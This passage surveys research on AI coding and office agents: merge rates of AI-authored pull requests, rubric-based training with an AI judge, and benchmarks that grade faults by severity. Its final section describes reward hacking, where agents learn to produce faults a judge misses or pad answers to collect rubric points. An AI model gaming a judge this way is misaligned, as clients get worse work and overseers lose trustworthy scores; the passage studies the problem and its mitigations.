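The agents in METR's maintainer study could not revise their patches after a review. Revision can fix faults that no test covers, such as code that ignores a project's conventions.

Suppose a maintainer accepts 40% of an agent's patches at first, and each round of comments makes half of the remaining patches acceptable. After two rounds, 85% are acceptable, but the maintainer has done an average of 1.9 reviews per patch instead of one. METR suggests comparing how long agents and people take to reach a finished patch. That comparison would include the time spent on revision, but nobody appears to have published one.

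In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, active developers were opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored.

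He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell gradually from 91% to 85%. These rates, applied to the monthly averages, imply that unmerged pull requests rose from about two per developer to nearly seven. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes fell slightly. The researchers conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they don't rule out slower or less visible damage.

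Developers decided what to ask for and could correct or discard the AI's work before opening a pull request, so the 85% merge rate covers only the work they chose to submit. It isn't comparable with the maintainers' acceptance rate for METR's agents, which had one attempt and no help. The changes were also small, with a median of 61 lines in April 2026, while the human-written solutions in METR's August 2025 study averaged over 500.

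Code review at the company also changed during the study. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written human review comment fell from 39% to 21%. A merge therefore became weaker evidence that an expert had read the code and approved of it. Reverts are an incomplete check too, because developers may repair a defect without reverting the change, and code can be hard to maintain without causing a failure.

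He et al. found that AI-authored pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than other pull requests and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development? (2026)* also found more comments on pull requests from four of the five agents it covered. Neither study compares expert ratings before and after the comments, so they don't measure how much human feedback improved quality.

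### Training on rubrics

Some researchers train models to meet professional standards, because correcting one deliverable doesn't necessarily improve the next. They base the reward on rubrics, with an AI judge marking each requirement, because automated tests can't supply it for work such as a legal memo or a floor plan.

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning*, trained Kimi-K2.7, an open model, on 1,465 expert-written questions about professional documents. All three work at Surge AI, a company that supplies training data. In the first round, the model answered each question without help. A copy of it then received the same question along with written feedback on an earlier attempt, and calculated how likely it would have been to write each token (a word or part of a word) of the new answer. The training signal for each token is

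λ(log q − log p)

where p is the token's probability without the feedback, q its probability with the feedback, and λ a fixed positive number. If feedback raises a token's probability from 20% to 40%, the signal is positive and training makes that token more likely. The model gradually learns to write as if it had already received the feedback.

In the next two rounds, the model wrote eight answers to each question, and GPT-5.4 Mini scored them using rubrics. The rubrics gave important requirements a weight of 1.0 and lesser ones 0.6 or 0.3. An answer that met requirements worth 1.0 and 0.3 but missed one worth 0.6 earned 1.3 / 1.9, or 0.68, minus any penalties for specific errors. Training made the model more likely to write answers like those that scored above the average of the eight.

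Mehta and colleagues then tested the model as an agent on the 220 public GDPval tasks, which were not part of its training:

| Result on GDPval | Before training | After feedback round | After first rubric round | After second rubric round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rubric score | 0.571 | 0.742 | 0.703 | 0.746 |
| Tasks with no credit | 54 | 10 | 29 | 10 |
| Tasks with at least 90% of the points | 43 | 55 | 72 | 53 |
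| Tasks with full marks | 6 | 8 | 13 | 9 |

Almost all of the rise in the average came from the feedback round, before any training on rubric scores. The first rubric round produced more near-perfect work, but the second lost most of that gain. Part of the rise in the average came simply from the model creating the file far more often after training. In some runs before training, it worked out a complete answer but never created the file.

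GPT-5.4 Mini, rather than human raters, scored the GDPval work. It also marked the training answers, so the trained model may partly have learned what this judge rewards. The last column comes from the third of three test runs. Mehta and colleagues set the other two aside because about 40% of the attempts had ended after a single message.

Some signs of more careful work don't depend on the judge. In a separate comparison, the agent ran a program to check its own deliverable on 14.9% of tasks after the first rubric round, up from 5.3% before it. In one task after the final round, the agent had to collect nine journal articles. It noticed that one download was an unrelated report and replaced it with the right article.

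Expert time is the main obstacle to rewarding a model with human judgments instead. Eight answers to each of the 865 questions in a rubric round make 6,920 answers. GDPval's experts needed 109 minutes for a first review, and at that rate, reviewing every answer once would take about 12,600 hours, or more than six years of full-time work. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained an agent on experts' preferences between long deliverables and then had other experts rate the results.

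Even AI judges can be too slow if they have to operate software. In *Agent-R² (2026)*, researchers trained a small model to produce office files and scored them against AI-generated rubrics. They chose not to let the judge use tools during training because that would have been inefficient. The judge received the files but couldn't interact with them, so it might miss faults that only appear when somebody uses the file.

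A single score at the end of a long task also doesn't show which steps deserve credit or blame. *DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) links each rubric item to the steps responsible for it and divides the reward accordingly. If an agent reads the right records but later miscalculates a refund, training can discourage the miscalculation without discouraging the record search. This method raised the original model's score by 5.3 points on τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. The score measures task completion, and the study's summary results don't include expert ratings.

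### Quality checks in completion benchmarks

A developer who optimises an agent to pass software tests has little reason to improve anything the tests don't measure. Adding expert standards to a benchmark makes faults the tests miss count against the agent's score, though it doesn't improve the work directly. METR's maintainer reviews and FrontierCode's mandatory requirements apply such standards to software.

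Newer benchmarks extend the idea to office work. *DAYJOB (2026)* gives the agent a brief request and a large collection of files, and requires its work to meet every item of a task-specific rubric. The judge can act in the agent's workspace to verify the result. For example, it could rerun a spreadsheet's calculations instead of only reading the totals.

*OfficeTown (2026)* grades faults by severity. A critical fault makes the work essentially unusable, while a major one substantially reduces its value. This prevents a high average from hiding a critical fault. For example, a payroll file that met 19 of 20 requirements but sent every payment to the wrong account would score 95% on a plain average.

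Seventy-one experts in eight fields reviewed the benchmark's tasks and rubrics, but not the agents' answers. Their review helps ground the rubrics and tasks in professional practice and makes the rubrics more credible, but someone still has to check that the judge applies them as an expert would. Neither benchmark comes with evidence that agents developed with it produce work that clients rate more highly.

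### Work that satisfies the critic but not the client

All of these methods can teach or push an agent to satisfy a stand-in for the client. For example, a worker–critic loop stops once the critic finds no more faults, so any that remain are mostly ones the critic can't detect.

Suppose 60 of 100 deliverables have a visible fault, such as a wrong label, and 30% of both those 60 and the other 40 have a hidden fault in a 3D file. A client would accept the 28 that have neither fault. If the critic loop gets every visible fault fixed but misses all the hidden ones, the client would accept 70, while a judge that also misses the hidden faults would accept all 100.

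Training can teach an agent to produce faults that the judge misses. For example, making an attractive picture with an image generator is easier than building a sound 3D model. If the judge looks only at the picture, training rewards the agent for using the image generator, and the client may get worse work as the scores rise.

This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse (2026)* tries to reduce it by changing the rubrics used for training. In the paper's experiments, the models trained on rubric scores also lost reward for answers longer than 4,096 tokens, with the deduction reaching its maximum of 0.5 at 8,192 tokens. This makes it harder for a model to gain points by padding an answer with everything the rubric might mention, but it doesn't penalize short answers that are wrong.

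Using the same standards to train and test an agent can hide faults in its work. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, warns that training signals and evaluations may share mistaken assumptions about what counts as progress. Mehta and colleagues took this risk by using GPT-5.4 Mini for both. Testing with a different AI judge would reduce the risk, though both models could still miss the same fault. A stronger safeguard is to have experts who had no part in the training open a sample of the finished files and decide whether they would use them.
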